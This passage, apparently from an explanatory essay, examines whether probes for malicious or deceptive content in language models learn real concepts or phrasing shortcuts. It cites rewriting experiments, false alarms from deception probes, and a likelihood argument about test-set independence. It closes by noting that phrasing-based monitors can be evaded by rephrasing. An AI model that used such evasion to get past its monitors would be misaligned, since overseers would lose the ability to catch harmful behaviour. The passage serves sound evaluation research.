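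Sceptics reply that datasets share more than they seem to. Wang, Wei and colleagues rewrote malicious prompts with harmless content in the same sentence structure, turning a request to make a bomb into one to make bread. Probes that had been at least 98% accurate on the original prompts classified only 8–37% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the rewritten prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes seem to have learned how malicious requests are usually phrased. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on deceptive models needs stronger evidence, makes a similar case about deception probes. These probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm, honest role-play and translations of someone else's lie.

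These experiments show what specific probes learned from specific data, so the failures are poor evidence that probes in general can't learn such concepts. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, which did little to stop it from relying on phrasing. Devbunova's probes behaved quite differently once format and purpose were no longer linked in their training data.

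Much of the disagreement is about whether the test sets are independent of one another. Suppose a model that has learned the concept has a 90% chance of doing well on any given dataset, and one that relies on a shortcut has a 30% chance. If the shortcut's presence in each of four datasets is independent of its presence in the others, four successes are $0.9^4/0.3^4 = 81$ times as likely for a model that has learned the concept as for one that relies on the shortcut. If researchers built all four datasets in the same way, the shortcut works in all of them or in none, and the ratio is only $0.9^4/0.3 \approx 2.2$. Four multiple-choice benchmarks are close to the second case. Success on one dataset in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer would be stronger evidence than success on several more in which it points to the right answer.

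A developer may not need to settle the question if the shortcut also works in deployment. A monitor that recognises the usual phrasing of malicious requests will catch many of them. But it will also flag the bread recipe, and anyone can evade it by rephrasing their request.
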